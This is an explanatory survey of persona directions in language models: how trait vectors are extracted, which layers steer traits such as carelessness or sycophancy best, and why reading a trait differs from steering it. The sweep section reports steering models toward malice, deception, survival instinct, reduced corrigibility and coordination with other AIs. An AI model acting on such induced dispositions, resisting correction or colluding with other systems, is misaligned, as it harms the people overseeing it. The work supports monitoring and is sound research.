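# Layer depth and dimensionality of persona representations in small and large language models

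## What is a persona direction?

A persona direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as warmth, malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. When a model gives a malicious answer, its activations differ in a fairly consistent way from those for a harmless answer, and researchers can represent the difference as a vector. Adding that vector to the activations while the model runs often makes its answers malicious, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Researchers use the terms persona direction, trait direction and persona vector more or less interchangeably.

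In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Lambert traces the idea to Word2vec, a word-embedding system in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was close to "queen". In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues applied it to character traits with an automatic procedure that turns a written description of a trait into a vector. Developers can use such vectors to watch a conversation for drift, to screen training data, or to counteract a personality change that training would otherwise cause. Each use requires choosing a layer and assumes that one vector captures the trait well enough. Most of the evidence on which layer to choose and whether one vector is enough comes from a handful of fairly small models.

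### Layers, hidden size and relative depth

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

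The number of coordinates in the residual stream is the model's hidden size, or width. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token after each of its 32 layers, so a 200-token answer produces about 26 million numbers. Interpretability researchers usually treat directions in this space, called features, as the meaningful units. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out this account for philosophers. A token's position along a direction reflects how strongly that feature is present at that layer.

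Models differ in depth, so a layer number means little by itself. Relative depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers, allows comparison across models. Layer 16 of 32, for example, has a relative depth of 0.5. The models in the table appear often in research on trait directions. The layer count for Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and its hidden size from *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's 8B and 70B models, and the configuration file for Llama 3.3 70B on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, matches the 70B figures. The figures for Google's Gemma models come from the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024).

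| Model | Layers | Hidden size | Relative depth of layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 4,608 | 0.43 |

(Beckmann and Butlin print 4,098 for the width of Gemma 2 27B; Google's own figure is 4,608.)

A larger model can differ from a smaller one in depth, width and training method. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B have the same width, but the Gemma model has 50% more layers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model has only 28. At a fixed parameter count, a deeper model has to be narrower. The Gemma Team compared deep and wide versions of its 9B model and chose the deep one, which averaged 52.0 on four benchmarks against 50.8 for the wide one. As a result, the 27B model has only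 four more layers than the 9B model, while its residual stream is more than a quarter wider. The training method also differs, because the 2B and 9B models were trained on the predictions of a larger teacher model and the 27B model was trained directly on text. Any difference between the trait directions of the 9B and 27B models could therefore come from the training method.

### The extraction recipe

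The procedure starts with a trait's name and a sentence or two of description. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ten traits, the two poles of each Big Five personality dimension. A strong commercial model first writes five pairs of system prompts (instructions placed ahead of a conversation), forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide. One prompt in each pair tells a model to show the trait, and the other tells it to suppress the trait. Half of the questions are used to build the vector, and the rest are reserved for testing it.

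Which model writes the prompts matters only moderately. Llama 3 8B averaged 9.60 on a personality benchmark with vectors derived from prompts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With prompts by a Qwen2.5 model of roughly one billion parameters, the average was 8.93, still higher than the 8.39 that Feng and colleagues got by simply naming the trait in the prompt.

The model under study then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt, so that activations related to a question's topic should largely cancel in the later subtraction. A separate judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) crossed 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, for 100 answers per trait, and had the judge rate both the trait and the coherence of the text. They kept only answers that passed both ratings. Without that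 filter, a model that ignored its instructions would add ordinary answers to the "malicious" group and weaken the contrast between the groups.

For every surviving answer, researchers record the residual stream at each layer and average it over the tokens of the answer. A second round of averaging, this time over answers, gives two vectors for each layer $\ell$: $\mathbf{m}^{+}_\ell$ for the answers that show the trait and $\mathbf{m}^{-}_\ell$ for those that do not. The trait direction is the difference in means:

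$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \mathbf{m}^{+}_\ell - \mathbf{m}^{-}_\ell$$

This yields one vector per layer, so 28 candidates in Qwen2.5-7B. To steer, researchers pick a layer and add a multiple of its vector to the residual stream $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ at every token the model generates:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_\ell$$

A positive coefficient $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In Lambert's illustration for malice, a coefficient of 0.5 produces slightly less ethical advice, 1.5 suggestions of manipulation, and 2.5 enthusiastic cruelty. It is not well established how far $\alpha$ can move from zero before the effect fades or reverses.

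In the standard version, researchers choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Some skip this search. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fixed layer 16 or 20 in advance based on earlier findings, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used the middle layer by default for their analyses. A layer number in this literature is therefore evidence about where a trait has most effect only if it comes from measurement rather than convention.

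Lu and colleagues also used a different contrast, comparing each role with the average of all roles instead of with its opposite. They prompted models to play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role (5 system prompts times 240 questions). They then averaged the model's activations over the answers in which a judge found the role sufficiently expressed. Their vectors describe whole characters and so provide only indirect evidence about single traits, although they repeated the procedure with 240 traits.

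Every variant of the recipe has two limits. First, "persona" has no agreed definition, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues concede, and in practice a direction for malice represents whatever the prompts elicit and the judge scores as malice. Second, the recipe needs a model that can express the trait. When the same group applied it to published training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, they could not extract vectors from the earliest ones, because the text was incoherent or failed to express the trait. Extraction first worked about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, though humour barely registered even at the end. A direction may exist before a model is fluent enough to reveal it, so a failed extraction in a very small model does not prove that the direction is absent.

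### A worked example

Suppose a model had a hidden size of 3, and that four answers gave these average activations at some layer. Two malicious answers give (5, 2, 2) and (3, 2, 4), with mean (4, 2, 3). Two harmless ones give (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1), with mean (2, 1, 1). The difference in means is

$$\mathbf{v} = (4,2,3) - (2,1,1) = (2,1,2),$$

and its length is $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert = \sqrt{4+1+4} = 3$.

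To read the trait from a new activation $\mathbf{h}$, one projects it onto the direction. Geometrically this means dropping a perpendicular from the point to the line and noting where it lands:

$$p = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The malicious mean has a projection of 16/3 (about 5.3) onto $\mathbf{v}$, and the harmless mean has a projection of 7/3 (about 2.3). A new activation of (1, 2, 1) has a projection of (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2, on the harmless side. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves it to (3, 3, 3), whose projection is 5, close to the malicious mean. This increases the projection by 3, the length of $\mathbf{v}$, and does not change the components perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$.

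The length of the vector is a nuisance in comparisons. A coefficient of 1 is a hard push where the difference vector is long and the activations are short, and a feeble one in the opposite case. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore rescaled the step:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_\ell}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_\ell\rVert}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so $c$ expresses the push as a fraction of that length. If the average length in the toy model is 4, the push above corresponds to $c = 0.75$. They needed this scaling to compare training snapshots, but the same problem arises when comparing layers or models of different sizes. An experiment that holds $\alpha$ fixed across layers may partly measure differences in activation length.

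### Reading a trait and changing it

Projection and steering use the same vector for different purposes. Projection is a form of reading, which means recovering a property from activations without altering them. Another form is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to recover the property. According to Lambert, the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced a word, predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait. But a successful reading establishes only a correlation. For example, malicious answers may also be curter than harmless ones, and the vector could capture curtness.

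Steering tests whether a vector causally affects the model's behaviour. A vector can fail this test because subtracting one average from another always gives some vector, whether or not the model uses it. Feng and colleagues built all ten of their vectors by the same method and tested them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the effects varied widely. As the coefficient rose from 0 to 1 to 2, the judge's score for carelessness rose from 2.8 to 83.8 to 96.2, while its score for self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 12.6 to 20.8. Judges from two other companies gave almost the same scores, so the gap is not peculiar to one judge. Feng and colleagues attribute it to safety training against selfish behaviour. That is plausible, but the self-interest vector might equally represent something that accompanies selfish answers without producing them.

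Steering toward a trait can leave its score flat because the model already shows the trait. Dependability scored 93.5 without steering and 92.7 at a coefficient of 2, but fell to 68.9 at a coefficient of −1. Tests that only try to increase a trait will miss such effects.

### Two questions about dimension

The number of directions a single trait uses can vary independently of the number all traits use together. In the three-dimensional toy model, sycophancy might occupy a single line, or a plane if flattery and giving in to a false claim shift the activations differently. Twenty traits with one line each could span all three dimensions or lie in a single plane.

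A difference in means always produces a single vector, so it cannot show whether a trait is represented along more than one direction. Finding additional directions requires other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

A set of trait vectors can have far fewer independent dimensions than it has vectors. The standard measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. Lambert reports a cosine similarity of −0.843 between Feng and colleagues' outgoing and solitary vectors, so the two are close to being opposite ends of one axis. Hidden size allows for thousands of orthogonal directions, but Lu and colleagues needed only 4 to 19, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation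 across their hundreds of role vectors.

### Why model size matters

Chen and colleagues extracted their original vectors from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a 7B and an 8B model, and Lu and colleagues used models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The systems people worry about are larger. Beckmann and Butlin estimate that Llama 3 70B is at most a twentieth the size of frontier systems, which implies that those systems have at least 1.4 trillion parameters. Someone who wants to monitor such a system with a method tuned on Qwen2.5-7B has to decide whether to use layer 20, the same relative depth (0.71), or neither, and whether one vector per trait is still enough.

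Comparisons within one model family would help most, but they are rare. Feng and colleagues provide a partial comparison using 800 dialogue scenarios, in which judges preferred steered over unsteered answers 78.4% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, 83.4% for the 7B model and 85.4% for the 14B model. This trend suggests that larger models may have better persona directions. However, the model in that system also selects which traits to adjust at each turn and by how much, so larger models may select adjustments better even if their directions are no better.

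## Which layers steer character best?

The extraction recipe yields one vector per layer. To choose among them, researchers can steer with each in turn and score the answers. In these layer sweeps, the best layer for models of up to about 8 billion parameters falls anywhere from a third to nearly three-quarters of the way through the network. It varies more by model family than by trait.

### Five layers of Qwen2.5-7B

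The main evidence on personality traits comes from Feng and colleagues, who added each of their ten Big Five vectors to Qwen2.5-7B at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of 28, always with a coefficient of 1. The table gives the judge's scores out of 100, with two rows for each Big Five dimension (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

| Trait pole | Unsteered | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
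|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 63.3 | 66.5 | 70.4 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 75.3 |
| Consistent | 51.1 | 52.7 | 55.0 | 59.8 | 68.6 | 59.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 84.4 | 17.5 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 48.3 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 84.4 | 63.9 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 37.1 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 93.6 |
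| Self-interested | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 14.1 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 21.2 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| **Average** | 49.4 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 71.4 | 56.7 |
| Relative depth | – | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Layer 20 had the highest average and the highest score for eight of the ten poles. The other two, dependable and calm, score above 93 without steering and vary by less than half a point between layers, so they give no basis for preferring one layer. Steering raised the average by 22 points at layer 20 and by between 7 and 8 points at layers 15 and 25. Carelessness accounts for more than a third of the gain at layer 20, but without it the gain is still about 15 points there, compared with about 7 at layers 15 and 25. The result for self-interest is weaker, because its best score is only 2 points above the next best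 and the same setting scored 12.6 in the coefficient test described earlier.

Testing only five layers gives a rough location for each peak. If each trait has a single peak, the peak for those eight poles could be at any layer from 16 to 24, a relative depth of 0.57 to 0.86. Carelessness rises from 15.6 to 84.4 and falls to 17.5 within ten layers, so layer 18 or 22 might work even better. With such wide gaps between tested layers, we can't tell from the table whether carelessness and outgoingness peak at the same layer.

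### Every layer of four models

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) made a finer search for a different set of seven behaviours, testing every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of them, sycophancy, is a character trait in the ordinary sense. The others are refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for short-term reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

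Raj built the vectors from pairs of opposed answers to the same question and measured how much steering changed the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. Raj first steered at every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1 to find the layer where this probability differed most between the two. Raj then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at that layer and at the four layers on either side, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.

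| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Mistral 7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Short-term reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| AI coordination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
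| Relative depth | 0.34–0.41 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.41–0.47 | 0.61–0.68 |

(Raj numbers the layers from 0 and divides by the index of the last one, which gives slightly higher depths, up to 0.52 for Llama 3.1 and 0.70 for Qwen2.5.)

The Qwen2.5 column fits the personality results well. Raj used different behaviours, prompts and scoring, but the best layer was still within three layers of layer 20 in every case. The Llama and Mistral models have much earlier best layers than the Qwen model despite having about as many parameters, so parameter count cannot explain the gap. Architecture, training data or post-training might, but Raj's comparison does not separate their effects.

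A layer could also look effective because any disturbance there changes the output. Raj checked this by adding random vectors of the same length as the behaviour vectors at the chosen layers. On average, the random vectors had almost no effect, while the behaviour vectors moved the probability by 0.124.

The multiple-choice scoring is a more serious limitation, because character mostly shows in free text. When the models wrote open-ended answers, steering at the chosen layers still worked for sycophancy. A judge's average score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination, however, increased with both negative and positive steering. The layers in the sycophancy row are therefore most likely to work for character traits too.

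### A fixed layer plus one chosen for each prompt

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered at two layers at once, one fixed for each trait and one that can change with every prompt. The second layer allows for the possibility that the best layer depends on the prompt as well as the trait. They took their vectors from 5,000 examples of high expression and 5,000 of low expression for each Big Five trait. They merged the vectors from all layers into one direction per trait, giving more weight to layers that separated high from low well, and added that same direction at whichever layers the procedure selected.

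To find the fixed layer, they gave the model short neutral prompts and added a very small multiple of the trait direction at one layer. They compared the probabilities for the next token before the push, $\mathbf{p}_0$, with those after it, $\mathbf{p}_\ell$, and gave each layer a score:

$$S(\ell) = \lambda_1 \lVert \mathbf{p}_\ell - \mathbf{p}_0 \rVert + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}_0 \,\Vert\, \mathbf{p}_\ell) + \lambda_3\, \phi_\ell$$

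The first term is the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives more weight to changes in tokens that were already likely. The third, $\phi_\ell$, is the share of prompts for which the most likely token changes. The weights $\lambda$ keep the three terms on a similar scale, and the layer with the highest score becomes the fixed layer for that trait.

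To choose the other layer, the procedure runs a simpler test on the actual prompt and picks the layer where the push changes the model's raw output scores most. The final intervention puts 80% of the weight on the fixed layer and 20% on the prompt-specific one. For Llama 3 8B, Bhandari and colleagues chart a single fixed layer per trait and a distribution of prompt-specific layers, since the latter vary by prompt.

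Combining a fixed layer with a prompt-specific layer steered character more strongly than using either alone. In Llama 3 8B, the average gap between high-trait and low-trait steering on a five-point scale was 2.64 for the combination, 1.47 for the fixed layer and 0.98 for the prompt-specific layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the gaps were 2.80, 2.06 and 1.60. (The paper gives 1.8 for the last of these, but its five trait scores average 1.6.) Raising the prompt-specific layer's share above 30% weakened steering and damaged general ability.

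These results support using more than one layer, but they are poor evidence about where traits have most effect. $S(\ell)$ does not measure the trait, so a layer can score highly because steering there changes the next token in some unrelated way. The prompt-specific results suggest that this happens. In Llama 3 8B, the prompt-specific layer used alone gave a gap of 1.70 for agreeableness but only 0.20 for neuroticism and 0.10 for openness. It is also unclear how much of the combination's advantage comes from adapting to the prompt, because the comparison did not include a pair of fixed layers, which might do equally well.

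### Good layers do not rescue every method

*The Steerable Self* compares three ways of changing Big Five traits in small instruction-tuned Llama models. Activation addition is the kind of steering described so far. Probe steering instead adds the direction that a trained probe uses to tell high from low expression. Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the trait direction:

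$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell - \frac{\mathbf{h}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{v}_\ell}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_\ell \rVert^2}\,\mathbf{v}_\ell$$

All three peaked at the same early to middle layers. Only activation addition shifted behaviour reliably in both directions, raising the average judge score by about 25% at the best layer.

Ablation may have failed because it sets the projection to zero, which need not correspond to a low level of the trait. In the earlier three-dimensional example, ablation would move every answer to a projection of 0, well below the harmless average of 2.3. The failure of the probe direction fits a wider pattern in which a direction that detects a trait does not necessarily change it. A layer sweep that uses an ineffective method could therefore test the right layer and still suggest that nothing there affects the trait.

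### How narrow is the effective band?

If the average gain in Qwen2.5-7B rises and falls in straight lines between the tested layers, it reaches half its peak at about layers 16 and 24. By this rough estimate, the band is seven or eight layers wide, a little over a quarter of the network. The band for carelessness would be narrower, since layers 15 and 25 gave less than a fifth of that trait's peak gain.

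Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, proposed a more formal measure, the effective layer count. They first trained small sets of additional weights that made a model write in a certain style. They then calculated how each layer's activations shift as those weights begin to take effect, which gives one steering vector $\mathbf{a}_\ell$ per layer. Each layer's share is its squared length divided by the total, and the count is the inverse of the sum of squared shares:

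$$p_\ell = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{a}_\ell \rVert^2}{\sum_r \lVert \mathbf{a}_r \rVert^2}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{\sum_\ell p_\ell^2}$$

Three layers with equal shares give a count of 3. If one layer has a share of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the count falls to about 1.5.

Across three styles (heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic language), the count averaged 7.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 11.1 for Mistral 7B (about a third of its 32 layers) and 20.3 for Gemma 4 E2B. But these are writing styles, not character traits, and the count measures the length of the vectors, not their effect on behaviour. Activation length changes with depth, so a layer can take a large share just because all its activations are long.

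A high effective layer count is no reason to expect that steering at many layers will help. Kunda and colleagues also compared steering at one layer with steering at all layers. With their main method, using all layers raised the share of answers in the requested style from 64.7% to 81.2% in the Qwen model. In Gemma, the share rose only from 32.0% to 34.3%, although Gemma's vectors were the most evenly spread across layers. In Mistral, it fell from 42.5% to 35.4%.

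Raj's data give a better indication of how wide the effective band of layers is, because one experiment kept the push at 20% of the typical activation length at every depth. It measured how much steering one behaviour changed the other six. Averaged over the four models, this side effect was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and at most 0.016 at the other six depths tested, which included 0.33 and 0.50. In a 32-layer model, those two depths are only about three layers from the peak. Side effects may occur in a narrower band of layers than the intended effect, but the pattern agrees with the sharp peaks in Qwen2.5-7B.

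### Strength, coherence and the choice of layer

A ranking of layers also depends on how hard researchers push at each one. Suppose $T(\ell,\alpha)$ is the trait score when steering at layer $\ell$ with coefficient $\alpha$, and $C(\ell,\alpha)$ is the coherence of the resulting text. A reasonable definition of the best layer is

$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \max_{\alpha:\; C(\ell,\alpha)\,\ge\,\tau} T(\ell,\alpha),$$

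where $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable coherence. In words, each layer gets the strongest trait expression it can produce before the text becomes too poor, and the layer with the highest such score wins.

Feng and colleagues used a simpler criterion, comparing layers with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 and no coherence limit. Strength matters a good deal in their model, since doubling the coefficient at the selected layer raised nervousness from 45.6 to 96.8. Steering at layer 15 with a coefficient of 1 raised it by only 6.5 points. A larger coefficient might close much of the gap with the selected layer or make the text incoherent first, and a sweep at one strength cannot show which would happen.

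Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait expression rose to a peak at low or moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. The best coefficient also depended on the data used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed.

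Bas and Novak did all of this at layer 15 of 32, which they took from earlier work. That layer falls within Raj's range for the same model, so it was probably a sensible choice for traits. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits (against 87.9 for prompting the same model), 71.3 for misaligned behaviours such as deception (against 69.4), 67.1 for archetypes such as pirates (against 88.7), and 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie (against 89.1). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That may be right, though they acknowledge that other layers might have worked better for the weak categories. The ranking of categories also depends on steering strength, since archetypes reached higher peaks than personality traits in their separate analysis of coefficients.

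Incoherent text can also inflate a trait score. Bhandari and colleagues chose the largest steering coefficient that kept average fluency at or above 3.5 on a five-point scale, but one of their sample answers for low conscientiousness still starts with a plan to improvise an essay and ends in broken, repetitive complaints. A judge could reasonably score that answer as careless, although part of the effect is the model failing to write properly. If coherence varies by layer, a layer where steering damages the text could therefore appear to steer character well.

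To limit the damage, Raj capped the fall in accuracy on three general benchmarks at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Under the 1-point cap, the best permitted coefficient was zero in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction; under the 3-point cap, it was zero in only one. Accuracy still fell on benchmarks the caps did not cover, including by an average of 10.2 points on school mathematics problems at the 3-point settings. Raj applied the caps only after choosing the layer, so the method could not select a layer with a slightly weaker effect but fewer side effects.

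Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, came closer to the full definition. For Big Five traits in 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they increased the steering strength at each layer until a fluency classifier rejected the output. One unit of strength was half the distance between that layer's average high-trait and low-trait activations. With vectors of length 1 instead, the best strength at some layers could be 10,000 units or more, far beyond the range of an ordinary sweep.

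With this search, steering beat a strong personality prompt in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. An earlier study with similar vectors had found the prompt better. Blas and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to their wider search. They also changed which tokens receive the vector, so the search may not fully explain the difference, but their result suggests that judging any layer by a few arbitrary strengths can be misleading.

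### "Middle layers" as a range

For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, "middle layers" means a relative depth of roughly 0.35 to 0.7. The best layers are between 0.34 and 0.50 in the Llama and Mistral models, and between 0.61 and 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B. The "early-to-mid" layers in *The Steerable Self* fit the Llama figures. Smaller models may differ, and neither of the sweeps with published layer numbers includes one.

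The best layer varies much less between traits within one model than it does between models. The best layers for Raj's seven behaviours span two layers in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and four in Llama 3.1. By contrast, the best layer for sycophancy is at a depth of 0.38 in Llama 2 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5. The personality sweep is too coarse to reveal differences of two or three layers, but it shows no sign of larger differences among the traits that respond to steering.

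A researcher who has found the best layer for one trait can therefore search near that layer for the next trait, but should not assume the same relative depth will work in another model family. The middle layer, a common default, would be a tolerable choice in Llama 3.1 8B. But in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 of 28 gave only about a third of the gain that Feng and colleagues obtained at layer 20.

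## Why can traits be read at layers where they cannot be steered?

The layer where activations reveal a trait most clearly is often not the best layer for steering it. Steering tends to work best between a third and three-quarters of the way through a model, but measures of how well activations separate a trait often peak near the end, and some probes already succeed at the first layer. A researcher might still start with the layer where the trait is clearest, because reading takes much less compute than steering. One pass through the model gives the activations at every layer, whereas a steering sweep needs a new set of answers for each layer.

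### Personas separate most clearly near the end

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for personas in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and IBM's Granite 7B, which all have 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. Their 14 personas were the Big Five traits, five ethical outlooks such as utilitarianism, and four political positions. For each persona, they had 300 model-written statements that matched it and 300 that did not.

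They took the residual stream at the last token of each statement and projected it onto the leading principal components, the directions along which the statements varied most. They then measured the separation between the two groups in four ways, using 100 statements from each. The simplest measure is the distance between the centres of the groups. The silhouette score compares a statement's average distance $a$ to its own group with its average distance $b$ to the other group:

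$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 0 means the groups overlap, and a score near 1 means they are compact and far apart. The table gives both measures for Llama 3 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31.

| Trait | Silhouette, layer 1 | Silhouette, layer 31 | Distance, layer 1 | Distance, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 27.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 27.5 |
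| Openness | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 27.6 |
| Extraversion | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 27.5 |
| Neuroticism | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 27.2 |

In all three models, the largest distances were in layers 20 to 31. By contrast, Raj found that steering worked best in layers 12 to 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 13 to 15 of Mistral 7B.

The distances between groups make the conflict look larger than it is. They grow about 70-fold, but activations usually get longer with depth, which moves any two groups apart even if they overlap as much as before. The silhouette score, which does not depend on overall length, rises much less. Cintas and colleagues also report that some personas separate better at earlier layers on some measures. Separation does improve with depth, but the claim that the improvement is concentrated in the final third rests mainly on the distances, which are the measure most sensitive to activation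 length.

The models in the trait-reading experiments were also processing statements supplied to them, while steering changes what a model writes. Recognising that a sentence sounds extraverted may use different activations from writing in an extraverted way.

Cintas and colleagues searched the last layer of Llama 3 8B for the coordinates that respond most to each persona, because that layer separated the groups best. The five personality traits had 312 of the 4,096 coordinates in common, and each had between 62 and 209 of its own. The five ethical outlooks had 719 in common. But Cintas and colleagues did no steering, so it is unknown whether changing those coordinates would change the model's character.

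Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tested both reading and steering personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, and a regression at each layer related activations to the characters' scores. The resulting directions distinguished adjectives typical of high scorers from those typical of low scorers, most accurately in the middle to late layers. When used for steering, they changed which statements about extraversion the model picked from a list, but had little influence on open-ended answers. Steering at other layers made no systematic difference, so in this case directions that were good for reading traits steered them poorly at more or less every layer.

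### Comparing the two at every layer

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison for emotions, measuring reading and steering layer by layer in three models that accept text, audio and images. Each push was a fixed fraction of the activation length at its layer, so differences in length cannot explain the results. Relative depths are in brackets.

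| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (0.96) | 20 (0.71) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.78) | 15 (0.47) |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.28) | 19 (0.53) |

In the Qwen model, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised a classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random vector did. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much. The paper's headline figure of 26 times compares layer 27 with steering at four layers at once. With 30 prompts, the uncertainty range for layer 18 just includes zero, but a larger sweep gave a rise of 0.19 at that layer.

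The seven-layer gap in the Qwen model overstates the difference between the best layers for reading and steering. Probe accuracy reached 95% of its peak by layer 20, so the best steering layer was also an excellent layer for reading. Because accuracy was nearly flat after that, the exact layer where it peaked means little. Across layers, probe accuracy and steering effect were positively correlated in all three models, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.55.

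### A probe that works everywhere

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a sharper gap between reading and steering, though it tested single-word concepts rather than traits. Prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," had one correct next word. The steering vector was the difference in mean activations between prompts with a chosen answer and prompts with other answers, and steering succeeded if it raised the probability of the chosen word. In Gemma 2 2B, a trained probe had over 93% accuracy at all 26 layers for all five groups of prompts, but steering at early layers had no effect.

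The probe's 93% accuracy may be weak evidence of what the early layers contain. Billa describes the probe as separating two groups, and the groups used for steering were very unequal. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the chosen answer, "November". If the probe had the same task, always guessing "not November" would score 98%, more than the probe did.

A second test in the same paper is more convincing. Billa trained a small network to correct the activations at a given layer so that the model's own output matrix would produce the right word. For the sequence prompts, this worked 91% of the time at layer 5. The answer was therefore recoverable well before the layers where steering had any effect.

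Billa's explanation is that steering depends on whether a concept is aligned with the model's output. To measure this, the study applies the final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, and checks whether the top-ranked word is correct:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{v}\,\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell^{(i)})\bigr)_v = t_i\right]$$

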